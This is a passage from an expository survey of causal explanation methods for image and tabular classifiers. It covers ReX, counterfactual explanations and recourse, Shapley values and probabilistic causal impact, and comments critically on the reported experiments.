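Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, and one vision transformer, ViT. Convolutional networks pass small filters over the image, and vision transformers cut it into patches and compare them. The photos came from three public collections, ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD, and from a "Photobombing" set that the team made by placing black shapes over ImageNet photos without changing the network's label.

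ReX had eight rivals, although one of them ran only on ResNet50. LIME divides the image into regions and fits a simple model to the network's answers on masked versions. RISE averages the network's answers over many random masks. Grad-CAM is a white-box method that uses the gradient at a late layer to highlight regions. None of the rivals normally returns a sufficient set of pixels, so the team applied step 7 of ReX to every tool's ranking. This table gives the average percentage of an ImageNet photo that each ranking needed to restore the class:

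| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 43.6 | 54.8 |

ReX needed the smallest part of the image on average for all three networks and all four sets of photos, though its lead over Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt was small. The paper's headline figure of 3% to 5% of the image is true only of the two convolutional networks. For ViT, ReX's averages range from 14% to 22%. The other tools also needed far more of the image for ViT, apart from KernelSHAP, which did badly everywhere. This suggests the difference comes mostly from the network.

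Size is a natural measure for sets that are supposed to be minimal, but ReX is designed to reduce it and the other tools are not. The remaining measures are fairer. Insertion measures how quickly the network's confidence in the class rises as pixels are revealed in order of rank, and deletion measures how quickly it falls as they are masked in the same order.

On ResNet50, ReX had the best insertion score for all four sets of photos. On ViT, LIME narrowly beat it on all four (0.73 against 0.69 on ImageNet). ReX did poorly on deletion, where lower is better. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, it scored 0.34, against 0.10 for GradientSHAP, which uses the gradient.

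Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a bad measure of an explanation. A photo may contain several separate parts that are each enough for the network to assign the label. Masking the most important part then leaves the others visible, so confidence stays high even if the ranking is excellent. One starfish photo with four such parts scored 0.32, worse than the 0.1 for a bison photo with only one. The argument has merit, but accepting it also means setting aside the standard measure on which ReX compares worst.

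The team got mixed results when it compared the explanations with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. For ResNet50 on VOC2012, 64% of the average ReX explanation was inside the outline, twice the share of any rival. On ECSSD, ReX reached 62%, below Grad-CAM at 67% and LIME at 65%. ReX was better at avoiding the black shapes in the Photobombing set, with 97% of its explanation outside them, against 85% to 92% for the others. The paper's claim that ReX outperforms the others on every measure except deletion is therefore too strong, though ReX is at least competitive on nearly all of them.

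ReX is also reasonably fast, taking about 6 seconds per image, including the final extraction of pixels. Grad-CAM took about 4 seconds with the same extraction step, which accounted for most of that time. LIME took about 4 seconds and RISE about 10 to produce their rankings, without extraction.

### Several explanations of one image

The bus and the starfish both have more than one sufficient explanation. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes MultEx, an extension of ReX that looks for several sufficient explanations of an image. It uses the same map of responsibility scores as ReX but searches it with a "searchlight", a circle that reveals the pixels beneath it and leaves the rest masked.

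The search starts with a circle at a random position. If the network doesn't return the original class, the circle grows a few times. If that fails, it returns to its original size and moves towards an area with higher average responsibility. Once the circle contains enough pixels to restore the class, the program trims the explanation by adding only pixels from inside the circle, in order of rank, as in step 7. After many searches, it keeps a group of explanations that overlap by no more than the user allows.

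For ResNet50, MultEx found at least two explanations with no overlap in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photos. Three was the most common number, and very few photos had more than six. But many of these explanations were weak. When each explanation had to preserve at least 90% of the network's original confidence, only 48% of photos had two or more. SAG, an earlier tool that searches a fixed grid of 49 squares, found two or more in 30% of photos at a similar setting. MultEx took about 15 seconds per image and SAG about 10.

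ResNet50 labels one photo of a tennis player "racket", and MultEx found three explanations for this label. Two contain part of the racket, and the network gives each a confidence of about 0.23. The third is part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two would have no reason to suspect that the network also responds to tennis clothes.

In general, no program could feasibly list every explanation, because in the worst case an image with n pixels has as many minimal explanations as there are ways to choose half of its pixels. A network that labels an image "green" when at least half of its pixels are green reaches this limit on an entirely green image, where any half of the pixels is enough. The applicant has two minimal explanations out of a possible three.

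### Necessary and complete explanations

A set of pixels can be sufficient for a class without being necessary for it. The network would still output "racket" if the shorts were masked and the racket stayed visible. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a necessary explanation as a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class when the rest of the image stays visible. For the applicant, the necessary explanations are {degree} and {experience, reference}, which are also the actual causes of her acceptance.

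A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary, which means that the network gives the class when only that part is revealed and stops giving it when only that part is masked. No smaller part of it meets both conditions. For the applicant, {degree, experience} is complete because the network accepts (1,1,0) and rejects (0,0,1), while {degree} is necessary but not sufficient. The complete explanations in this example are the same as the sufficient ones, but in images they are usually larger.

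To look for a complete explanation, the program starts with two copies of the image, one fully masked and one fully visible. It goes through the pixels in order of responsibility, revealing each one in the first copy and masking it in the second. It stops when the network assigns the original class to the first copy and no longer assigns it to the second.

The class of the second image can be informative too. In one photo of a colobus monkey, masking the complete explanation changed ResNet50's label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The masked pixels cover the muzzle, so the network seems to use the muzzle to tell the two apart and the rest of the image to recognize a monkey. In a photo of a washbasin, the remaining pixels produced the label "toilet seat".

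A sufficient explanation can also have much lower confidence than the original image. The network's confidence was 0.6 for the washbasin photo but only 0.04 for its sufficient explanation, which can be enough to rank first among a thousand classes. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a threshold, δ. An explanation is δ-confident if the network's confidence for it is at least δ times that for the original image, so with δ = 0.5 the washbasin explanation would need at least 0.3.

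The program also searches for complete explanations whose confidence matches the original to four decimal places. After finding an ordinary complete explanation, it reveals further "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches. It chooses pixels with high responsibility if the confidence is too low, and pixels with low responsibility if it is too high. The complete explanation for the washbasin had a confidence of 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the whole photo. The program had revealed 82% of the image by the time it brought the confidence down to 0.6.

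Kelly and Chockler ran these methods on ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin, another transformer. Finding all the types of explanation took about 6 seconds per image on the first two networks and 16 on Swin. Averaged over all the networks and photos, the explanations sufficient to restore the class covered about 4% of the image with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. Explanations that also reproduced the network's original confidence covered 53% with ReX's ranking and 54% with LIME's, so ReX's large advantage almost disappeared when the confidence had to match.

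### From ladybug to newt

Adding more pixels from the same photo to a sufficient explanation can change the label. Kelly and Chockler found an example in a photo of a ladybug. ResNet50 labels the whole photo "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and it gives the same label to the sufficient explanation alone. When they revealed a few more pixels from the photo, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The paper gives the number of extra pixels as 10 in a caption and 20 in the text.

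Image classifiers are therefore not monotonic. A sufficient explanation from ReX establishes the class of one masked image, with certainty, because ReX has run the network on that image. It doesn't establish the class of images that show more of the photo but not all of it. A stronger definition could require the pixels to keep the class however much of the rest of the photo is visible, but the pixels for "ladybug" would not meet it.

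Without monotonicity, a sufficient explanation and a necessary one can also lie in completely different parts of the photo. In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient explanation shares at least one pixel with every necessary one. If they shared none, masking the necessary one would lose the class while leaving the whole sufficient one visible. That can't happen in a monotonic classifier, because adding pixels to a sufficient set never loses the class.

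Kelly and Chockler also define explanations that must hold over a set of contexts, which can include every partly masked version of the image. Their program only approximates this, because it tests two images at each step. It could easily miss the masked version of the ladybug photo that the network classifies as a newt. Chockler and colleagues considered a stricter requirement, that the explanation's pixels guarantee the class whatever values the other pixels take, but they expect this would make the explanations much less intuitive.

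### Masking values and their critics

By default, ReX sets masked pixels to 0. A different value can give a different explanation, as in the earlier example of the blank form that the network accepts, and no colour counts as empty for every network. According to *3D ReX* (2025), which extends ReX to three-dimensional brain scans, Uzunova and colleagues (2019) and Lenis and colleagues (2020) found such fixed values unsuitable for medical images. They instead used other networks to fill the masked area with plausible content.

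In reply, *3D ReX* cites Blake and colleagues (2024), who used ReX with a masking value of 0 on MRI slices of brain tumours and found that its explanations agreed well with the areas people had marked. This agreement is encouraging for such scans, which already have a dark background, but it is weaker evidence for other images. It also doesn't show that another masking value would give the same result.

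As a more general remedy, Kelly and Chockler replace the single masking value with a function that can assign a different value to each pixel, so the hidden area could be filled from another photo. If the network gives the same classification when a set of pixels is shown against many backgrounds, that result depends much less on any one background. However, their experiments set every masked pixel to 0.

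Another objection is that a few scraps of a photo on a black background look nothing like the images the network was trained on, so its output may be a poor guide to how it handles real photos. Chockler and colleagues point out that a partly blocked photo, such as one with a person in front of a bus, is a valid input. This point is weaker for images with 97% of their pixels hidden, because the shapes in the Photobombing set left enough of each object visible for the network to give it the same label.

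The confidence of 0.04 for the washbasin suggests that the concern is justified for at least some explanations. A confidence threshold helps, but it makes the sets larger and can't make the images realistic. A network can still assign high confidence to an image unlike any it was trained on.

Some explanations are also too small for people to recognize. The ReX documentation includes a ladybird whose explanation covers about 0.04% of a 224 by 224 image, or 20 pixels. Chockler and colleagues respond that an explanation should reveal the information a network uses, even if it makes no sense to a person. Kelly and Chockler say they don't claim that causal explanations are easier to interpret than others.

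That answer is reasonable for someone who audits networks and needs to know that 20 pixels can produce the label "ladybird". But a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis would learn little from 20 scattered pixels. The answer also weakens the case for judging tools mainly by the size of their explanations. Chockler and colleagues themselves argue that the sets from ReX are already so small that shrinking them further is useless.

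## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that the network classifies differently. A masking method replaces hidden features with preset values, while a counterfactual method also searches for the new values. The explanation often takes the form of a sentence such as "If your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, the bank would have offered you a loan." This example is adapted from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who were responding to European data protection law. They wanted to help people understand, contest or change automated decisions without making companies reveal how their systems work.

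Running the network once on the counterfactual input is enough to verify that it gets a different class from the original. Proving that it is the nearest such input is much harder, because it requires showing that no closer input changes the class. Most methods return the nearest one they can find without proving this.

### Searching for a nearby input

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that solves

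min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input and x′ is the candidate.
- f(x′) is the network's score for the candidate, and y′ is the desired score.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs.
- λ sets how much missing the desired score counts compared with distance.

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of training. It starts from a random x′, follows the gradient to reduce the total, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starts and keep the best result. Despite the paper's title, the search needs grey-box access because it uses gradients, but the person receiving the explanation doesn't need to look inside the network.

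To measure distance, they divide the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median, and add up the results. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding absolute changes also tends to give counterfactuals that alter only a few features, whereas adding squared changes tends to alter many features slightly.

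The choice of distance matters a great deal in their example of a network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. This table gives the changes that would raise one student's predicted grade to the average:

| Input | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
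| Squared changes | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared changes, race limited to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Weighted absolute changes, race limited to 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

A race of −0.3 is meaningless, and a grade average of 5.3 is above the usual maximum of 4. The last row is easier to understand and shows that the prediction depends on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual with race unchanged would not show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

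We can measure distance from the accepted applicant (1,1,1) by the number of changed entries. The nearest counterfactual is (0,1,1), the same applicant without a degree, because the network rejects it and no other single change reverses the decision. The next nearest is (1,0,0), at a distance of two. If losing a degree counted as three changes instead of one, (1,0,0) would be the nearest.

Wachter and colleagues' weighting usually fails for yes/no features like these because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero if more than half of people have the same value. In that case, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation instead.

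Other searches don't need gradients. The "growing spheres" method samples points at increasing distances from the original input until the network assigns one a different class, which requires only black-box access. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) also lists genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best candidates, and solvers that can guarantee how close their answer is to the nearest counterfactual. Solvers need the network's formula, and a later section covers what they can prove.

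### Actual causes and adversarial examples

The applicant's nearest counterfactual changes only the degree, and {degree} is also an actual cause of her acceptance. But an actual cause consists only of features, while a counterfactual explanation also includes their new values. The new value adds little for a yes/no feature, which has only one other value, but it matters a lot for a salary or a pixel, which can take many.

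Actual causes and nearest counterfactuals also differ in what they minimize. An actual cause contains no unnecessary features, however large the changes to them must be. This is why {experience, reference} is an actual cause, even though the corresponding counterfactual isn't the nearest. A nearest counterfactual can also change more features than any actual cause contains. Suppose a large enough rise in either salary or savings would secure a loan. If distance is based on squared changes, the nearest counterfactual may be a smaller rise in both, but the pair is not an actual cause because changing one of them would be enough.

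An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. DeepFool produces such examples by looking for the smallest change to an image that makes the network classify it differently. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". Adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many pixels, which people can barely see. The altered image reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't show people which visible features matter.

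Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images fool networks because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual explanation should therefore be a possible input as well as one close to the original. In 2017, they thought counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain image classifiers, because nobody could describe precisely enough what makes an image realistic.

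### Why this and not that?

When a network has many classes, a useful explanation depends on which alternative the person has in mind. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, gives the example of a network that labels a picture "crow". The bird's beak and feathers help to explain the label, but they don't explain why the label isn't "magpie", since magpies have them too. In the question "Why P rather than Q?", P is the fact and Q is the foil.

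Miller defines the answer with structural causal models and the conditions AC1 to AC3. A contrastive cause consists of some features, their actual values and a second set of values, where:

- The actual values are part of an actual cause of the fact.
- The foil is false in the actual context.
- The second values are part of an actual cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.
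- No feature has the same value in both sets.
- No larger set of features meets these conditions.

Miller applies this to a simple classifier of insects and spiders. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, including compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. These two differences are the contrastive causes of "bee rather than fly". The number of legs is also an actual cause of the label "bee", since an animal with seven legs would be labelled "unknown", but it is not part of the contrast. Changing only the bee's wings would also give "unknown", so getting the label "fly" requires changing both the wings and the stinger.

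According to one of Miller's theorems, if the fact and the foil are the only possible outcomes, actual causes and contrastive causes involve the same features. The applicant appears to be a counterexample. Experience and the reference together are an actual cause of her acceptance. But if she had neither, restoring just one would reverse the rejection, so the absence of both is never part of a minimal cause of rejection. Under the definition as printed, experience and the reference are each a contrastive cause on their own.

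People also ask why two real cases had different outcomes. Miller cites a study in which clinicians using a diagnostic system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. The answer has the same form, but the second set of values comes from a real patient. Miller also covers comparisons between two versions of a model, such as a network before and after an update.

### Advice on what to change

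Algorithmic recourse is advice on what someone can do to get a better decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a different input without explaining how to reach it, so it isn't recourse, though it looks similar. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one in which some variables change and all others stay constant. In a structural causal model, computing a counterfactual instead involves changing a variable and then recomputing everything that depends on it.

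Karimi and colleagues show how this affects the cheapest advice. A bank grants a loan if salary + 5 × account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. The nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in the bank. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that

Balance = 0.3 × Salary + other money

The applicant's savings from salary are $22,500, so the other money is $2,500. An intervention that raises the salary to $85,000 leaves the other money unchanged and brings the balance to $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

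| Change | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Balance up by $5,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Salary up by $10,000, balance fixed | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 |
| Salary up by $10,000, balance follows | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Karimi and colleagues measure a change by dividing its size by the range of that feature. By this measure, the extra $5,000 in the bank is about twice as large a change as the $10,000 rise in salary. A search that treats the features as independent would miss the smaller change, because under that assumption the rise would leave the applicant $15,000 short.

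Ignoring these links can also produce advice that doesn't work. In another of their examples, the advice from a network is to plant rice at a higher altitude to increase the yield. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield might not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that the advice is certain to work if the features are independent of one another.

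They also tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whose application for $1,938 was classed as risky, the nearest counterfactual changed his age to 38. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 refused applicants, advice from ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than their method's advice with a logistic regression model, and 65% more with a decision tree. These results assume that the causal equations, which they estimated by linear regression, are correct, and the advice could be wrong if those equations are wrong.

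Wachter and colleagues leave out causal models because they are hard to build and explain. They also argue that treating features as independent is reasonable when someone is checking their file for mistakes. This is a good defence for that use, since correcting a wrongly recorded salary doesn't change the bank balance, but it is much weaker when the explanation is used as advice.

### Several equally near answers

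An applicant with a degree but no experience or reference, (1,0,0), is rejected. Adding either experience or a reference would reverse the decision, and both changes have a distance of one. An applicant who could get a reference next week but would need a year to gain experience would want to know about both. If the employer reports only one change, it chooses which one the applicant learns about.

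Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which their method can find by starting the search from different random points. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for several at once and rewards differences between them. According to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), DiCE uses a hinge loss to judge whether a candidate is correct. This loss stops penalizing a candidate once its score is far enough on the desired side of the boundary, so the search doesn't have to hit an exact score.

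### Realistic tables and images

A counterfactual can be close to the original and still describe someone who is unlikely to exist. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets, and ran the methods on neural networks and simpler models. No method was best on every measure. Wachter and colleagues' method and CADEX, which is based on adversarial examples, gave close counterfactuals, but some were in regions with little real data. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features.

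Two methods, PPCEF and CCHVAE, almost always reached the desired class with plausible inputs. Both learn what real data look like and use this to guide the search. The result for PPCEF calls for some caution, because two of the benchmark's creators helped develop PPCEF, and the benchmark measures plausibility with the same type of model that the method uses.

Another remedy is to train the network to have plausible counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) does this by using counterfactuals during training. This reduced a measure of implausibility by about 6% on images of handwritten digits and about 10% on three real tabular datasets, but had no significant effect on two others.

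Many recent methods for images use diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) traces this approach to DiME, which uses the classifier's gradient to steer the steps towards the desired class. ACE instead starts with an adversarial search and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful.

Even a realistic image can change class because of a quirk of the network that has little to do with the visible edit. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* by training a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the first. If a counterfactual also changes the second network's answer, it is less likely to depend on a quirk of the first network's weights.

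They compared DiME, ACE and FastDiME with their own method, SCE, on photos of celebrities that a network had classified as smiling or not smiling. In a second version, they added a copyright tag that was correlated with smiling, so that the network would learn to rely on it. The table gives the percentage of attempts that changed the network's answer and, among these, the percentage that also changed the copy's:

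| Method | Changed, ordinary photos | Also changed the copy | Changed, tagged photos | Also changed the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 34.0 | 55.9 |
| DiME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 12.4 |
| FastDiME | 100.0 | 78.0 | 57.5 | 14.8 |
| SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

All four methods did reasonably well on the ordinary photos. On the tagged ones, DiME usually changed the network's answer, but only about 11% of its attempts also changed the copy's answer. SCE avoids many such failures by searching with a smoother imitation of the network, whose gradients are less affected by small irregularities. Using an imitation gives SCE an advantage in a test that also uses one. In some settings, SCE found fewer counterfactuals than other methods, including 53% against DiME's 93% on images of tissue samples.

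Repairing the network with the counterfactuals gives better evidence for SCE. A simulated user who knew the right answers used the counterfactuals to correct the training data for the tagged photos. On photos without the misleading correlation, the repaired network made 70% fewer errors with SCE's counterfactuals, 38% fewer with ACE's, and 3% fewer with DiME's.

SCE also prevents later searches for the same photo from repeating earlier changes. For one smiling face, it found two changes that each altered the network's answer. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other put a black outline around the face but left the smile unchanged. Someone who saw only the make-up image might wrongly conclude that the network relies only on the mouth.

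Other recent work tries to make the edits faster or easier to understand. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the edits to the regions that matter most to the decision, and reports a speedup of more than 30 times over its baseline. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) guides the edits with concepts that people can recognize, instead of with a separate classifier that has to work on noisy images.

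### After the network is retrained

A lender may retrain its network while someone spends a year following the lender's advice. Training involves random choices, so even two runs on the same data can produce networks that disagree about some inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that early work found ordinary counterfactuals to be fragile for this reason.

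Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the problem on four tabular datasets. They trained five small networks on each and made 200 changed versions of every network, for example by using new starting weights, different training data or a different number of units. They then checked how many counterfactuals for the original networks still reached the desired class. The table compares Wachter and colleagues' method with the standard version of RobX, which is designed to withstand retraining:

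| Dataset | Wachter: still valid | Wachter: distance | RobX: still valid | RobX: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 67.8% | 1.16 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| Diabetes | 58.6% | 0.45 | 100.0% | 1.36 |
| Wine quality | 60.2% | 0.31 | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| Home-equity credit | 52.1% | 0.44 | 100.0% | 0.96 |

Depending on the type of change, the new versions of the networks disagreed with the originals on an average of 1% to 5% of test cases, yet about a third to a half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed. This is probably because a search for the nearest input stops close to the boundary between classes, where a small shift can reverse the answer.

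RobX tests whether a candidate is far enough from the boundary by running the current network on 1,000 copies of it, each with small random changes. If the network's confidence in the desired class is too low or varies too much, RobX moves the candidate towards a training example that passes the test. Its advice therefore stays valid for longer, but the changes it recommends are roughly 1.7 to 3 times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method.

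Some methods offer guarantees, but these cover only certain changes to the network. APΔS gives a probabilistic guarantee against small random changes to the weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights. RNCE guarantees that a counterfactual remains valid under every change to the weights up to a fixed size. This guarantee doesn't cover retraining, but RNCE's counterfactuals remained valid in 98% to 99% of all the tests. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that a different way of retraining could invalidate many of these counterfactuals.

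## Average causal effects and interventions inside the network

A counterfactual explanation describes one changed input. An average causal effect covers many inputs with a single number: how much the output changes, on average, when an intervention sets a feature to one value instead of another. For a yes/no feature X and an output Y, it is

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

Here E is the average over contexts, and do(X = 1) is another way to write the intervention [X ← 1].

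Suppose the applicant's three features are independent fair coin flips, so all eight rows of the table are equally likely. With degree set to 1, the network accepts everyone who has experience or a reference, which is 3/4 of applicants. With degree set to 0, it accepts nobody, so the average causal effect of a degree is 0.75. With experience set to 1, the network accepts everyone with a degree, which is 1/2 of applicants. With experience set to 0, it accepts only those with both a degree and a reference, which is 1/4, so the average causal effect of experience is 0.25. The effect of a reference is the same.

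These averages are a poor guide to how a feature affects any one applicant. For example, the accepted applicant (1,1,1) would still be accepted if she lost only her experience. A feature's average effect can even be zero when changing that feature would reverse every decision. If a network accepted people with either experience or a reference but not both, the effect of experience would be positive for half the applicants and negative for the other half, so the effects would cancel out.

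### Effects of features and concepts

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) introduced this measure to explain neural networks. The paper treats the network as a structural causal model. As *Contrastive ACE* (2021) describes it, each unit is a variable, and an equation computes its value from the units in lower layers. For a feature with many values, such as salary, each value has its own effect relative to a baseline value. *Neural Network Attributions* also gives an efficient way to estimate the effects for inputs with many features, and a version of the method for recurrent networks, which process sequences.

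*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to features that influence one another. The direct effect is the effect of changing a feature while everything it influences stays at its baseline value. The indirect effect is the effect of changing only what the feature influences while the feature itself stays at its baseline. The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the two, but this isn't always true. Suppose employers give references to everyone with experience and to nobody else, and giving people experience raises the acceptance rate from 0 to 1/2. If either experience or a reference alone would also raise it to 1/2, the direct and indirect effects add up to 1, twice the total effect.

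People often ask about concepts that aren't single features, such as a smile in a photo or the gender of a person in a sentence. The effect of a concept is defined like the effect of a single feature, but the intervention must change every feature that expresses the concept and no others. If "has worked before" means having both experience and a reference, setting both to 1 instead of 0 raises the acceptance rate from 0 to 1/2. In a sentence, the intervention might replace "man" with "woman". Changing a photo requires an image generator like those used for counterfactuals, and the measured effect then includes the effect of any unintended edits.

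### Shapley values

An average effect doesn't divide the credit for one decision among the features. Shapley values do, using a rule from game theory for sharing what a group has earned together. Starting from a blank input, we reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the output. The order affects the result, so each feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For the applicant (1,1,1), with (0,0,0) as the blank input, there are six:

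| Order of revealing | Feature that turns rejection into acceptance |
|---|---|
| Degree, experience, reference | Experience |
| Degree, reference, experience | Reference |
| Experience, degree, reference | Degree |
| Experience, reference, degree | Degree |
| Reference, degree, experience | Degree |
| Reference, experience, degree | Degree |

The degree gets 4/6, and the other two features get 1/6 each. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the starting point, and here that difference is 1.

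The choice of starting point matters as much as the choice of masking value. Many versions start from the average output instead of a blank input. If each feature is a coin toss, the network accepts 3/8 of all applicants, so only 5/8 is left to divide among the features. The degree then gets 11/24, and experience and the reference get 1/12 each.

Researchers disagree about what should happen to the features that have not yet been revealed. Suppose a network reads only experience and accepts anyone who has it. Half of all applicants have experience, and exactly the same people have a reference. The table gives the Shapley values for someone with both, starting from the average output:

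| Version | How hidden features behave | Experience | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | As in people with the same revealed features | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | Independently of the revealed features | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if experience produces references | They respond only to changes in their causes | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if references lead to experience | They respond only to changes in their causes | 1/4 | 1/4 |

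The observational version credits the reference because seeing one reveals that the applicant has experience. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) recount the dispute in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that hiding a feature is an intervention, and that the observational version can credit a feature with the importance of others correlated with it. In the same year, Heskes and colleagues proposed the causal version, in which changing a feature also changes whatever it influences.

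The interventional version is better for finding out which features the network uses, and it correctly assigns the reference zero. To do this, it runs the network on combinations of features that no real applicant has, such as experience without a reference, and the network may behave strangely on them. The causal version is better for predicting what would happen if people's circumstances changed. It requires a causal model of the features, and reversing one arrow in that model can change the answer, as the last two rows of the table show.

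Urbaniak and colleagues argue that even the causal version fails to measure responsibility. In one example, a signal X determines M, which determines Y, with random noise added at each step. When all three variables equal 1 and their average is 0.5, X and M each get a score of 0.25 for Y, although X acts only through M. When all three are at their average, every score is zero, because there is no departure from the average to divide up. They also object that Y gets a score of 0.125 for M, although Y is an effect of M. This objection is fair to raise against a theory of what caused M, but not against an explanation of a network that predicts M from X and Y, because such a network does use Y.

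### Joining necessity and sufficiency to actual causes

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score called probabilistic causal impact (PCI), which builds on three quantities from Judea Pearl. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would have been different without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome, given that neither occurred. The third is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

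Their main example shows why these quantities are not enough. A bank checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It lends to 5% of the men who fail the check, none of the women who fail, and 90% of the women who pass. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she were a man with the same credit, her chance of a loan would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If she were a woman with good credit, it would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Alice's credit is therefore more important than her sex by Pearl's third quantity, although the bank probably never checked it.

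To handle such cases, PCI borrows the contingency from the definition of actual causes. Instead of asking whether some contingency works, it asks how often a random one does:

1. Draw values for the random factors in the model.
2. Draw a set of candidate causes, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model with the candidates at their actual values, and check that the outcome stays the same.
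4. Run it again with the same random factors but with the candidates changed, and check that the outcome is different.

With yes/no outcomes, a feature's score is the share of draws in which it is among the candidates and both checks succeed. Other outcomes need a different scoring rule, such as the distance between the two results.

For Alice, the variable to hold is whether she failed a credit check. If she was never checked, it is held at "no", and then changing her gender can win her the loan but changing only her credit can't. When the variable is held in half of the draws, gender scores 0.263 and credit 0.199. These printed scores include an extra factor of 2/3. Under the paper's main definition they should be 0.394 and 0.298, so gender still ranks first. But credit would rank first again if the variable were held in fewer than about 16% of draws.

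PCI can also give a positive score to a feature that has no effect. Suppose the applicant's form records whether she is left-handed, which the network ignores, and that all 15 non-empty sets of her four features are equally likely to be drawn. Eight of these sets include left-handedness, and changing the whole set reverses the decision for the five that also contain the degree or both experience and the reference. Left-handedness therefore scores 5/15, while experience scores 6/15 and the degree 8/15. In one test, Urbaniak and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a variable they know to be irrelevant, but users of a real network may not have such a variable. Changing only one feature at a time would also solve the problem, but it would miss joint causes such as {experience, reference}.

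The paper also proves a correspondence between its score and actual causes in a fixed context. The proof assumes that every combination of candidates and held variables can be drawn, that every alternative value is possible, and that no candidate is completely determined by the others. Continuous variables need further conditions. Under these assumptions, every actual cause has a positive score, and every set of facts with a positive score satisfies AC1 and AC2, though it may contain unnecessary parts. The actual causes are therefore exactly the sets with a positive score that contain no smaller set with a positive score.

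This result concerns exact scores, and finding all the positive ones still requires checking every set. Sampling saves time but can miss a rare contingency. To measure the trade-off, Urbaniak and colleagues made copies of the example with Suzy and Billy and required every bottle to break. Exhaustive search reached its 60-minute limit at 17 variables, where it had 65,025 combinations to test. PCI reached 73 to 145 variables in the same time, depending on its settings.

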